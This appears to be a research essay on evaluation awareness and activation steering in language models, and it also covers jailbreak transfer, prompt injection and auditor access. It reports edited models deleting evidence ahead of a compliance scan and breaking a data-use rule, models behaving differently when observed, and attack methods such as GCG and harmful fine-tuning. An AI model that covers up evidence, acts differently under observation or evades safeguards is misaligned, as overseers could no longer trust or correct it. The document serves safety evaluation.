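In the cover-up test, suppressing any of the 14 vectors made Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention testing less often, but only some of these edits led to misaligned actions. Even the edit with the largest effect left its rate of misaligned actions below that of its unedited predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which was about 11%.

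As a control, Anthropic steered against ten random latents, scaled to the same length as the other latents. This reduced mentions of testing by less and caused no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that not every edit of that size would have had the same effect. The control is weaker for the four vectors from pairs of texts, because Anthropic did not standardise their lengths.

The counts are also small. If a model takes no misaligned actions on 100 prompts, its true rate could still be about 3%, so a vector that produces one or two of them doesn't clearly differ from the controls. A rate of 8–9% is harder to attribute to chance, even though it is the highest of 14 results.

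In one example, the model played an assistant that had been sharing a company's proprietary techniques with students. It found that a compliance scan was due and that it could delete the evidence during system maintenance without leaving a log. The unedited model refused to delete anything and didn't mention a test. After Anthropic suppressed the vector that contrasts testing with conversation, the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should.

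Such silence is unusual when the model misbehaves without an edit, and Anthropic considers two explanations for it. The edit may have made the model take every action the scenario offered without considering the ethics, or it may have weakened the model's reasoning. If either is right, the deletion is poor evidence that the model hides a plan during tests.

Another example fits the damage explanation less well. In an audit, Anthropic suppressed the latent for fake or suspicious content, and the model trained a classifier on user data marked "DO NOT USE". It wrote that this violated the policy but that it wanted the best performance. The edited model still recognised the rule, so the edit had not destroyed its understanding of the situation. In the audits generally, the additional misbehaviour was going along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, rather than pursuing harmful goals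 of the model's own.

Anthropic repeated the cover-up and sabotage tests on a version of the model from earlier in training. Suppressing evaluation awareness increased misaligned actions more in this version than in the final one, sometimes to above Claude Sonnet 4's rate. Anthropic infers that some of the improvement during training probably came from evaluation awareness, but that the model's behaviour also improved in other ways. Such comparisons help interpret a test result, because a rate of 8% means little until we know how much the same kind of edit changes other models.

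### Results for later models

As a different kind of control for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic made steering vectors from ordinary sentence pairs, such as one saying that a train arrived and one saying that it left. These vectors came from the same procedure as the awareness vectors but had nothing to do with alignment.

Only the awareness vector that contrasts testing with conversation had a clear effect in the audits. Suppressing it moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with human misuse and harmful system prompts. Rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes stayed near zero, even when mentions of testing fell substantially. Scores for sycophancy and for helping to deceive users also stayed near zero, and two biology tests gave no sign that the model had been hiding its abilities.

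In an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed vectors for recognising a test, for sensitivity to monitoring, and for behaving differently when observed. Suppressing each of the three moderately increased misaligned behaviour in the audits, again mainly cooperation with misuse, but the average stayed below that of the unedited Opus 4.6. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The vector for behaving differently when observed is the hardest to interpret because it comes from descriptions of an agent's conduct as well as its circumstances.

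Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations seem largely to distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that suppressing evaluation awareness did not raise the measured rate of self-preservation in either of the two models where the researchers tried it.

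### What else the edit removes

If the vector also carries some of the model's caution, suppressing the vector will cause misbehaviour whether or not the model behaves differently in tests. Anthropic raises this possibility for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and can't rule it out, but considers it less likely because the texts used to make its contrastive vectors don't mention good or bad behaviour, and the latents don't appear to represent ethics.

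Later work on another model suggests that this isn't enough reassurance. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied QwQ-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They looked for MLP neurons whose activity differed between sentences in which the model mentioned a test and the rest of the same reasoning. Only 3 of the 147 sentences mentioning a test contained explicit refusal wording, but the neurons they found still contributed to refusal.

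They fixed each selected neuron at its average value outside those sentences. With 5,000 neurons fixed, the model rarely mentioned tests, but it also refused less often. It refused less even in replies where it wouldn't have mentioned a test anyway, and losing the written remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals.

Feng and colleagues tested how much of the fall in refusals came from the edit disturbing refusal directly. They applied directional ablation to the edit so that it no longer changed an MLP layer's output along the refusal direction. The corrected edit still suppressed mentions of tests, but it restored about half of the lost refusals. About half of the apparent effect of evaluation awareness therefore came from changing the refusal signal. The rest could come from unspoken awareness, or from other refusal directions that the correction did not cover.

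Different vectors can also have the same effect, so an effect on behaviour is not enough to identify the concept a vector represents. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered GPT-OSS-20b with vectors related to sycophancy and others related to scheming, and both increased evaluation awareness by similar amounts. Evaluators who had tried only the scheming vectors might have concluded that scheming increases evaluation awareness. The sycophancy result suggests that the increase might instead come from the model inferring what researchers want.

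### How the edited state can differ from real use

Subtracting a vector can put the model in the wrong state even if the vector represents only evaluation awareness. Subtracting a fixed amount at every token can leave some of the awareness in place or push it below its usual level in real use. If the projection onto the vector is 3 at one token and 1 at another, and the usual level is 0.5, subtracting 2 leaves 1 at the first token, which is too high, and −1 at the second, which is too low. Setting the projection to 0.5 at both tokens would avoid both errors along that direction.

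The edit also leaves the test prompt unchanged, including its artificial details. In real use, when a model isn't suspicious, its input usually contains nothing suspicious. The edited model processes an implausible story without some of the activity that would mark it as implausible, and perhaps no natural input produces that combination.

Some signs of a test may also be reasons for caution in real use. A user planning a crime may describe a contrived scenario, and a model may resist partly because the scenario looks fake. Anthropic suggests that considering whether it is in a test may be part of how Claude Opus 4.6 recognises misuse. If so, a real criminal's request would trigger the same caution, and suppressing that caution makes the model less safe than the unedited model would be in real use.

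The model may also remain aware that it is being tested after the edit. Anthropic looked for this awareness in Opus 4.6 during the blackmail test, using a tool that interprets activations at 50 randomly chosen tokens of each reply. Suppressing the testing vector nearly eliminated mentions of a test and substantially reduced unspoken awareness, which nevertheless remained fairly common. The method counts a reply as aware if one or more of the 50 interpretations suggest a test, which can inflate the rate. If the tool gave false positives at 2% of tokens, independently of each other, it would flag 64% of replies from a model with no awareness.

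A probe can also mislead by disturbing the model in general. When Feng and colleagues edited 30,000 neurons in QwQ-32B on prompts it had not yet begun to answer, an awareness score fell by 1.98, but editing the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it by 1.07. More than half of the 1.98 reduction could therefore come from general disturbance.

A prompt can sometimes change a model's behavior more effectively than an activation edit. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports on a model whose rate of producing a certain marker depends on whether it seems to be in an evaluation. Adding text that said the model was not being evaluated pushed the rate close to zero on every dataset. Text saying that the model was in deployment worked much less well, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Activation steering was less effective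 than the prompts. Evaluators who edit activations because they assume no prompt can change the model's view of whether it is being evaluated should test that assumption first. A model that distrusts what testers tell it may react differently.

### Models that resist steering

A model sometimes corrects itself while an edit is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain ordinary things, such as how to calculate a probability, while boosting an unrelated latent at every generated token. They tuned the boost so that first attempts averaged 30 points out of 100. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B answered the probability question by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a better answer.

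The largest model restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered replies, while the four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. None of the 7,892 unsteered replies contained a restart. These figures count only explicit restarts, so they miss any recovery that isn't stated in the reply.

The restarts are weak evidence that models detect unusual activations, because steering also produces unusual text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, more often than a steered model given the same kind of opening. The text alone is apparently enough to cause a correction, but it doesn't fully explain what happens afterwards. Under steering, the model continued its own corrections better than it continued on-topic openings of the same length supplied by the researchers.

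In safety tests, a lack of misbehaviour after an edit can be misleading, because the model may have resisted the edit and undone part of its effect. Setting 26 latents associated with self-correction to zero reduced the rate of restarts by about a quarter. Telling the model to stop if it noticed itself going off topic raised the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%, including restarts that didn't improve the answer. Two evaluators who use different prompts could therefore get different results from the same edit. An edit that meets no resistance may still produce an unnatural state, since even the largest model usually failed to correct edits that the researchers had deliberately made irrelevant.

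### Internal and input attacks on the same models

A failure found by editing activations could be a useful warning even if no input produces the edited state, as long as models that fail under edits also tend to fail under new prompts. Che and others examined this approach in 2025. According to Mishra and colleagues, Che and others treat prompt tests as a lower bound on how badly a model can behave, and introduce attacks on activations and weights that expose failures more reliably.

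An attack that exposes more failures does not necessarily predict the failures that prompts will cause. Suppose internal attacks succeed on 90%, 60% and 30% of requests for three models, and new prompt attacks succeed on 30%, 20% and 10%. The internal attacks overstate the risk threefold but rank the models correctly, so a developer could use them to choose the safest. If the prompt attacks instead succeeded on 10%, 30% and 20%, the internal attacks would still overstate the risk for every model, but they would rank the model safest against prompts as the least safe. A relationship measured on one group of models may also fail for a model with different training, as happened with the Llama model that, after latent adversarial training, resisted a forced opening but not steering.

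Jiang and colleagues compared both kinds of attack on the models they had trained to comply when they added a fixed vector. They propose a Latent Vulnerability Score, which measures how much safety a model loses for a given internal push. If S is a harmlessness score, y the normal reply, y′ the reply after adding a perturbation δ to the activations, and ‖δ‖ its length, the score for one prompt is

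max(S(y) − S(y′), 0) / (log(1 + ‖δ‖) + 0.0001).

A model's score is the median over prompts. For a two-point loss of harmlessness, the score is about 0.83 if the perturbation has length 10 and 0.43 if it has length 100, so making the perturbation ten times as long only about halves the score.

The altered models scored 2.5 to 3.1 times higher than the originals at the layer where Jiang and colleagues had added the vector. The team also ran an internal attack that had to find its own direction, using perturbations no larger than the vector. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests for which this attack succeeded.

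| Model | Score, original → altered | Internal attack success, original → altered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.22 → 0.56 | 3 → 54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.23 → 0.71 | 9 → 86 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.08 → 0.22 | 48 → 82 |

Random perturbations succeeded at most 12% of the time, so the altered models had a specific weakness. The attack could find it without being given the vector.

The score is less useful for comparing different model families. The original Qwen model has the lowest score, although the internal attack succeeded on it far more often than on the other two original models. The two measures use different perturbation limits and different judges, which may explain some of the mismatch. The score also measures how much safety a model loses relative to its normal behaviour, so a model that is already openly harmful scores close to zero. Jiang and colleagues recommend reading the score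 alongside the model's normal replies and the attacks' success rates.

They then ran GCG, the search over tokens, on both Llama models with the same settings and 25 harmful requests. The attack got the altered model to give harmful replies to 13 requests and the original to 4. Among the searches that made the target opening likely enough, the median number of steps was 21 for the altered model and 166 for the original. In this case, the model that was more vulnerable to edits to its activations was also easier to attack with text.

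That supports using internal attacks as a warning, but only for one architecture and a weakness the researchers had built in. In a small survey of four released models with safety training, only Qwen2.5-7B complied clearly more often when steered in the harmful direction (16 of 60 requests) than when steered in a random direction (8 of 60). Jiang and colleagues did not show that this weakness made the model easier to attack with prompts.

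### Controls that would make a failure informative

An evaluator needs to know how often the same edit makes a safe model misbehave. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden tendency to misbehave in real use, and an edit exposes it in 80% of them. If the edit also causes misbehaviour in 20% of the other models, a model that misbehaves after the edit has a 31% chance of having the tendency. If it causes misbehaviour in 2% of the other models, the chance rises to 82%.

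Researchers can estimate these rates with models whose behaviour in real use they already know. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training various models to act differently in evaluations. Feng and colleagues report that steering one such model made it behave in tests more as it does in deployment, even while a cue that it was in a test remained. This shows that the method can reveal a real difference. Running the same edits on similar models without the difference would show how often the edits produce false alarms.

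For each model, the evaluator should also test many random vectors of the same length as the awareness vector, applied at the same layers and token positions, and report the full range of results. The evaluator should derive some control vectors from unrelated pairs of texts, because vectors from real activations may affect a model differently from arbitrary directions. The evaluator should choose the steering strength before seeing the misbehaviour rates, then confirm the result on new prompts. Otherwise, trying many vectors and strengths will eventually produce a high rate by chance.

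Repeating the test with the refusal component removed from the edit, as Feng and colleagues did, would show whether the edit disables refusal directly. Testing the edited model on harmless tasks that need careful reasoning would help detect damage. Fluent text doesn't rule out damage, since Jiang and colleagues note that a model can write coherently from activations that may lie outside its natural range.

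An evaluator needs activations from real use to support a claim about deployment. With users' permission, a developer could collect them from serious tasks as well as routine coding. The developer could then set awareness in the test to the level found in those activations and check whether the rest of the test's activations also move closer to those from real use. If they move further away, the test is weak evidence about deployment, however often the model misbehaves.

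The most direct check is to look for an input that causes the same failure. Evaluators can replace invented documents with real ones, remove the details that the model cites as signs of a test, and run the model on the new input without editing its activations. If the model then deletes the files, the failure is reachable, and evaluators don't need to interpret the vector to show this.

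## Who can induce which states

An engineer at the company that built a model can overwrite any of its activations, while most of the company's customers can only type text into it. Others have a level of access in between, such as an app developer who writes the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. The table orders these kinds of access roughly from weakest to strongest.

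| Access | What the person sets | Which states follow |
|---|---|---|
| Chat text | The words in the user's turn | Those of token sequences that keep the template and the developer's instructions, including any text the model then writes |
| System prompt or start of the reply | Tokens outside the user's turn as well | Those of more token sequences |
| Token probabilities | Nothing more, but the person sees how likely each next token is | The same states, more of which a search can find |
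| *First break: inputs no longer have to be tokens* | | |
| Soft prompts | Any vectors in place of token embeddings | Whatever the unedited layers compute from those vectors |
| *Second break: the person changes the network itself* | | |
| Activation edits | Any vector at a chosen layer and position | Any state at that layer, and whatever later layers compute from it |
| Fine-tuning through a developer's service | Examples for further training | Those of a network with new weights |
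| Full weights | Everything above, without the developer's filters or records | Any state |

Someone who can't take part in a conversation may still supply some of its tokens by writing a web page or email that the model reads. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for instructions hidden in such text.

*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* proves that every output vector has an input that produces it, but this theorem applies only after the first break. After the second break, the old reachable set no longer describes which states the network can reach. Suppose someone retrains the toy network so that h1 = ReLU(1.6x) and leaves h2 alone. The reachable set now runs from (0, 1) to (1.6, 0), and every permitted input above about 0.83 makes the network fail. The proof that no permitted input causes a failure is correct for the original network but doesn't apply to the retrained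 one.

Customers of a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers, can sometimes cross the second break too. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) cite OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5, which retrains the model on a customer's examples without revealing the weights. They also cite studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. The developer can at least screen the examples customers submit.

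### How much control continuous vectors add

Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, measured how much more of a model's output a person can control after the first break. Each test used a random context and a random target of t tokens. Gradient descent then looked for vectors to add at the first a positions so that the model would continue with the target. Fort recorded the share of target tokens that the model predicted correctly, and defined t_max as the target length at which this share falls to half. In eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the results fitted

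t_max = κa,

where κ is a constant for each model. For Pythia-1.4B, κ was about 119 in one set of experiments, so controlling eight vectors should give a t_max of 952 tokens. The measured value was 910.

Fort describes each vector as determining about 119 output tokens. This overstates the control, because at t_max the model gets about half of the target tokens wrong. The test also supplied the correct earlier tokens for each prediction, whereas in ordinary generation one wrong token could change everything after it.

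Fort calls these activation attacks, but the detailed experiments added the vectors directly after the embedding layer and did not modify later layers. The attacks are therefore closer to soft prompts than to steering at a middle layer, and the experiments measure the effect of the first break rather than the second.

Fort replaced tokens at the start of a 40-token context in the smallest Pythia model, trying the whole vocabulary at each position in turn. Forcing the model to output one chosen token took about 12 replacements, and forcing four took about 33.

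| Pythia-70M | Vectors | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens controlled per position | 24.2 | 0.12 |
| Bits the attacker sets per position | 8,192 | about 16 |
| Bits the attacker sets per bit of output | 21.7 | 8.3 |

A vector gave about 200 times as much control as a token but contains over 500 times as many bits. Tokens therefore gave more control per bit, which Fort attributes to the model's training on tokens rather than arbitrary vectors.

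A better token search could close only part of the gap. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, there are *V^a* ways to fill *a* positions and *V^t* possible targets of length *t*, so replacing *a* tokens can't produce every target when *t* is greater than *a*. Vectors don't reach this limit until the target is far longer, because 8,192 bits can specify about 524 tokens.

These figures don't measure how many tokens a jailbreak needs. Fort's targets were random strings, which a model would almost never write unprompted. A harmful answer is usually text that the model can already produce, so an attacker may only have to get the model to comply instead of refusing.

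The vectors also worked when they were far from the output. In Pythia-70M, κ did not fall noticeably with up to 100 tokens between the edited positions and the output, and it was still about 8 with 2,000. This matters for systems that insert retrieved documents as vectors instead of text. Fort points out that whoever controls the retrieval in such a system controls activations without having the model's weights. Ordinary users can get a more limited form of this access through image inputs.

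### Access to find an input and access to use it

Finding a jailbreak by following gradients requires access to a model's weights, but anyone who can type a prompt can use the result. A person can also search on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and use the result to attack a closed one.

Token probabilities also help only with the search, because seeing them doesn't change which inputs someone can send. Suppose changing one word raises a model's chance of complying from 0.1% to 1%. Someone who sees only the replies would probably need hundreds of samples to notice the difference, but someone who sees the probabilities of the first words of a refusal may notice it after one query. Someone who holds the key to a cryptographic backdoor doesn't need to search.

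Activation edits and soft prompts transfer between models less easily than text does. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains why with two networks that compute the same function. The first has activations h and output w · h. The second rotates every activation by a matrix Q⁻¹ and compensates by using Qᵀw in place of w. An input that makes one network fail makes the other fail too. But adding a vector δ to the activations changes the first output by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ). If the rotation is random and the vectors have 4,096 numbers, the edit that works best on the first network typically has about 1/64 of the effect on the second, and is equally likely to push the output in either direction.

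Gupta and colleagues optimised soft prompts of 80 vectors on eight language models and tried them on other models with vectors of the same length. Most of these prompts did not make the other models more harmful, although some transferred between models with closely aligned representations. Text transferred better in their tests on vision-language models. Suffixes optimised on two of these models succeeded on 0% to 100% of requests to the others, depending on the model.

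### How well text transfers to closed models

Transfer rates vary greatly with the attack method. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* recounts that the original GCG attack, optimised on two open models, succeeded more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% on GPT-4 and Claude 1. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), GCG prompts that had already worked on Qwen3-8B succeeded only 2.0% of the time on o4-mini and 2.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the best method in the same test reached 64.0% and 71.3%. GCG's failure to transfer is therefore weak evidence that a closed model is safe from attacks found on an open one.

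In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) optimised prompts as continuous vectors on Qwen2.5-14B and then turned them into text. The conversion reduced the success rate from 37.1% to 30.3% on average. This was a small loss compared with that of the German soft prompts, which stopped working altogether when Akar replaced each vector with the nearest token. Wu and colleagues started from readable jailbreaks and penalised vectors for moving far from them, which probably made the conversion easier.

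They produced two sets of prompts. One favoured vectors where the attack score was high and stable, and the other favoured vectors where small changes had a large effect on the score.

| Closed model | High and stable score (%) | Sensitive to small changes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.1 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.9 | 43.5 |

The starting prompts were already jailbreaks, so part of this success may not come from the search on open weights. All three closed models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently. The second set was less successful on Qwen2.5-14B itself but transferred better to every other model, so an attack's success rate on an open model can be a poor predictor of how well it will work on other models.

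Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that a jailbreak prompt's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models were more similar. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on each of 20 open-weight models and scored ten replies per prompt. They measured similarity by how often two models placed the same harmless prompts close together in activation space. Some dissimilar pairs of models also had high transfer, but no very similar pair had low transfer.

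Training one model to imitate another's replies to harmless requests made the two models more similar, and jailbreaks found on the imitator then worked better on the original. All the models in this experiment had open weights. If the result extends to hosted models, ordinary replies that no filter would block could help someone search for those models' weaknesses.

Attacks may transfer less well from open to closed models than in the opposite direction. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), prompt injections that worked on GPT-5, a closed model, also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that was easier to attack. Many injections that defeat a weak model fail on a more robust one, so an attacker who can search for injections only on less robust open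 models would be at a disadvantage.

Some attacks nevertheless work widely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which people submitted 63 nearly identical injections that together succeeded on nine models and 21 of the 41 harmful behaviours tested. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that attacks in an earlier competition also transferred well between models, which suggests that models share weaknesses and could fail at the same time.

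### Open and hosted models

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can set any of its internal states directly, without finding an input that produces it. A standard that counts only reachable states, or only findable ones, therefore gives no protection against people who misuse their own copies.

Making a model safe in every internal state helps more, but not enough, because someone with the weights can also retrain it. A developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to know what people could make it do after modifying it. Mishra and colleagues describe a study by Wallace and others that estimated this by maliciously fine-tuning open-weight models in high-risk domains and comparing them with the leading models.

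Reachable states still matter when a company runs an open-weight model for its customers. A customer who can only type to the company's copy can't steer it as they could a downloaded one. But prompts found on the downloaded copy should also work on the hosted one, unless the company's instructions or filters stop them.

For a hosted closed model, considering only reachable states may be enough to protect against misuse, provided the developer keeps the weights secret and doesn't offer steering or unrestricted fine-tuning. If someone steals the weights, everyone who obtains a copy belongs in the last row of the access table. The developer's guarantee about prompts may still be true, but those people are no longer limited to prompts.

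If only findable states count, the assessment of a hosted model depends on events outside the developer's control. When another company publishes a similar open-weight model, attackers may be able to search it for inputs that also work on the hosted model, so some of the hosted model's states may become findable. Restrictions on a hosted model also achieve less as open models approach it in ability, because someone who can't steer the hosted model can steer an open one instead.

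### What access auditors need

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need access to a model's internals even when its users will have none. With only inputs and outputs, an auditor can prove that failures exist but can't rule out others. Access to weights, activations and gradients lets an auditor search for failures more effectively, edit activations and fine-tune the model. When they wrote in January 2024, publicly known outside audits of leading models had relied mainly on inputs and outputs.

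Attackers can run their searches on open models, which strengthens the argument. An auditor who can only send prompts to a hosted model may have weaker search tools than an attacker who can download a similar model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats access to inputs and outputs as the minimum an audit requires, and says this access has the advantage of showing how the system behaves in practice. A product may have filters that block a prompt before the model reads it or a reply before the user sees it, and tests on the bare model miss their effect. Casper and colleagues see a drawback to testing only the whole product, because the auditor can't tell whether the model is safe or the filter is hiding its failures.

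Auditors can search with gradients and activation edits, then enter any prompts they find into the finished product. They should report the success rate of each step separately and state what access each required.

Developers worry that giving auditors deeper access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues propose software that runs an auditor's tests on the developer's computers without letting the auditor copy the weights. This software is hard to design because an auditor may be able to reconstruct weights from some of the values it returns. Casper and colleagues also propose secure rooms for auditors who need unrestricted access, and compare this arrangement to on-site inspections of nuclear facilities, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors.
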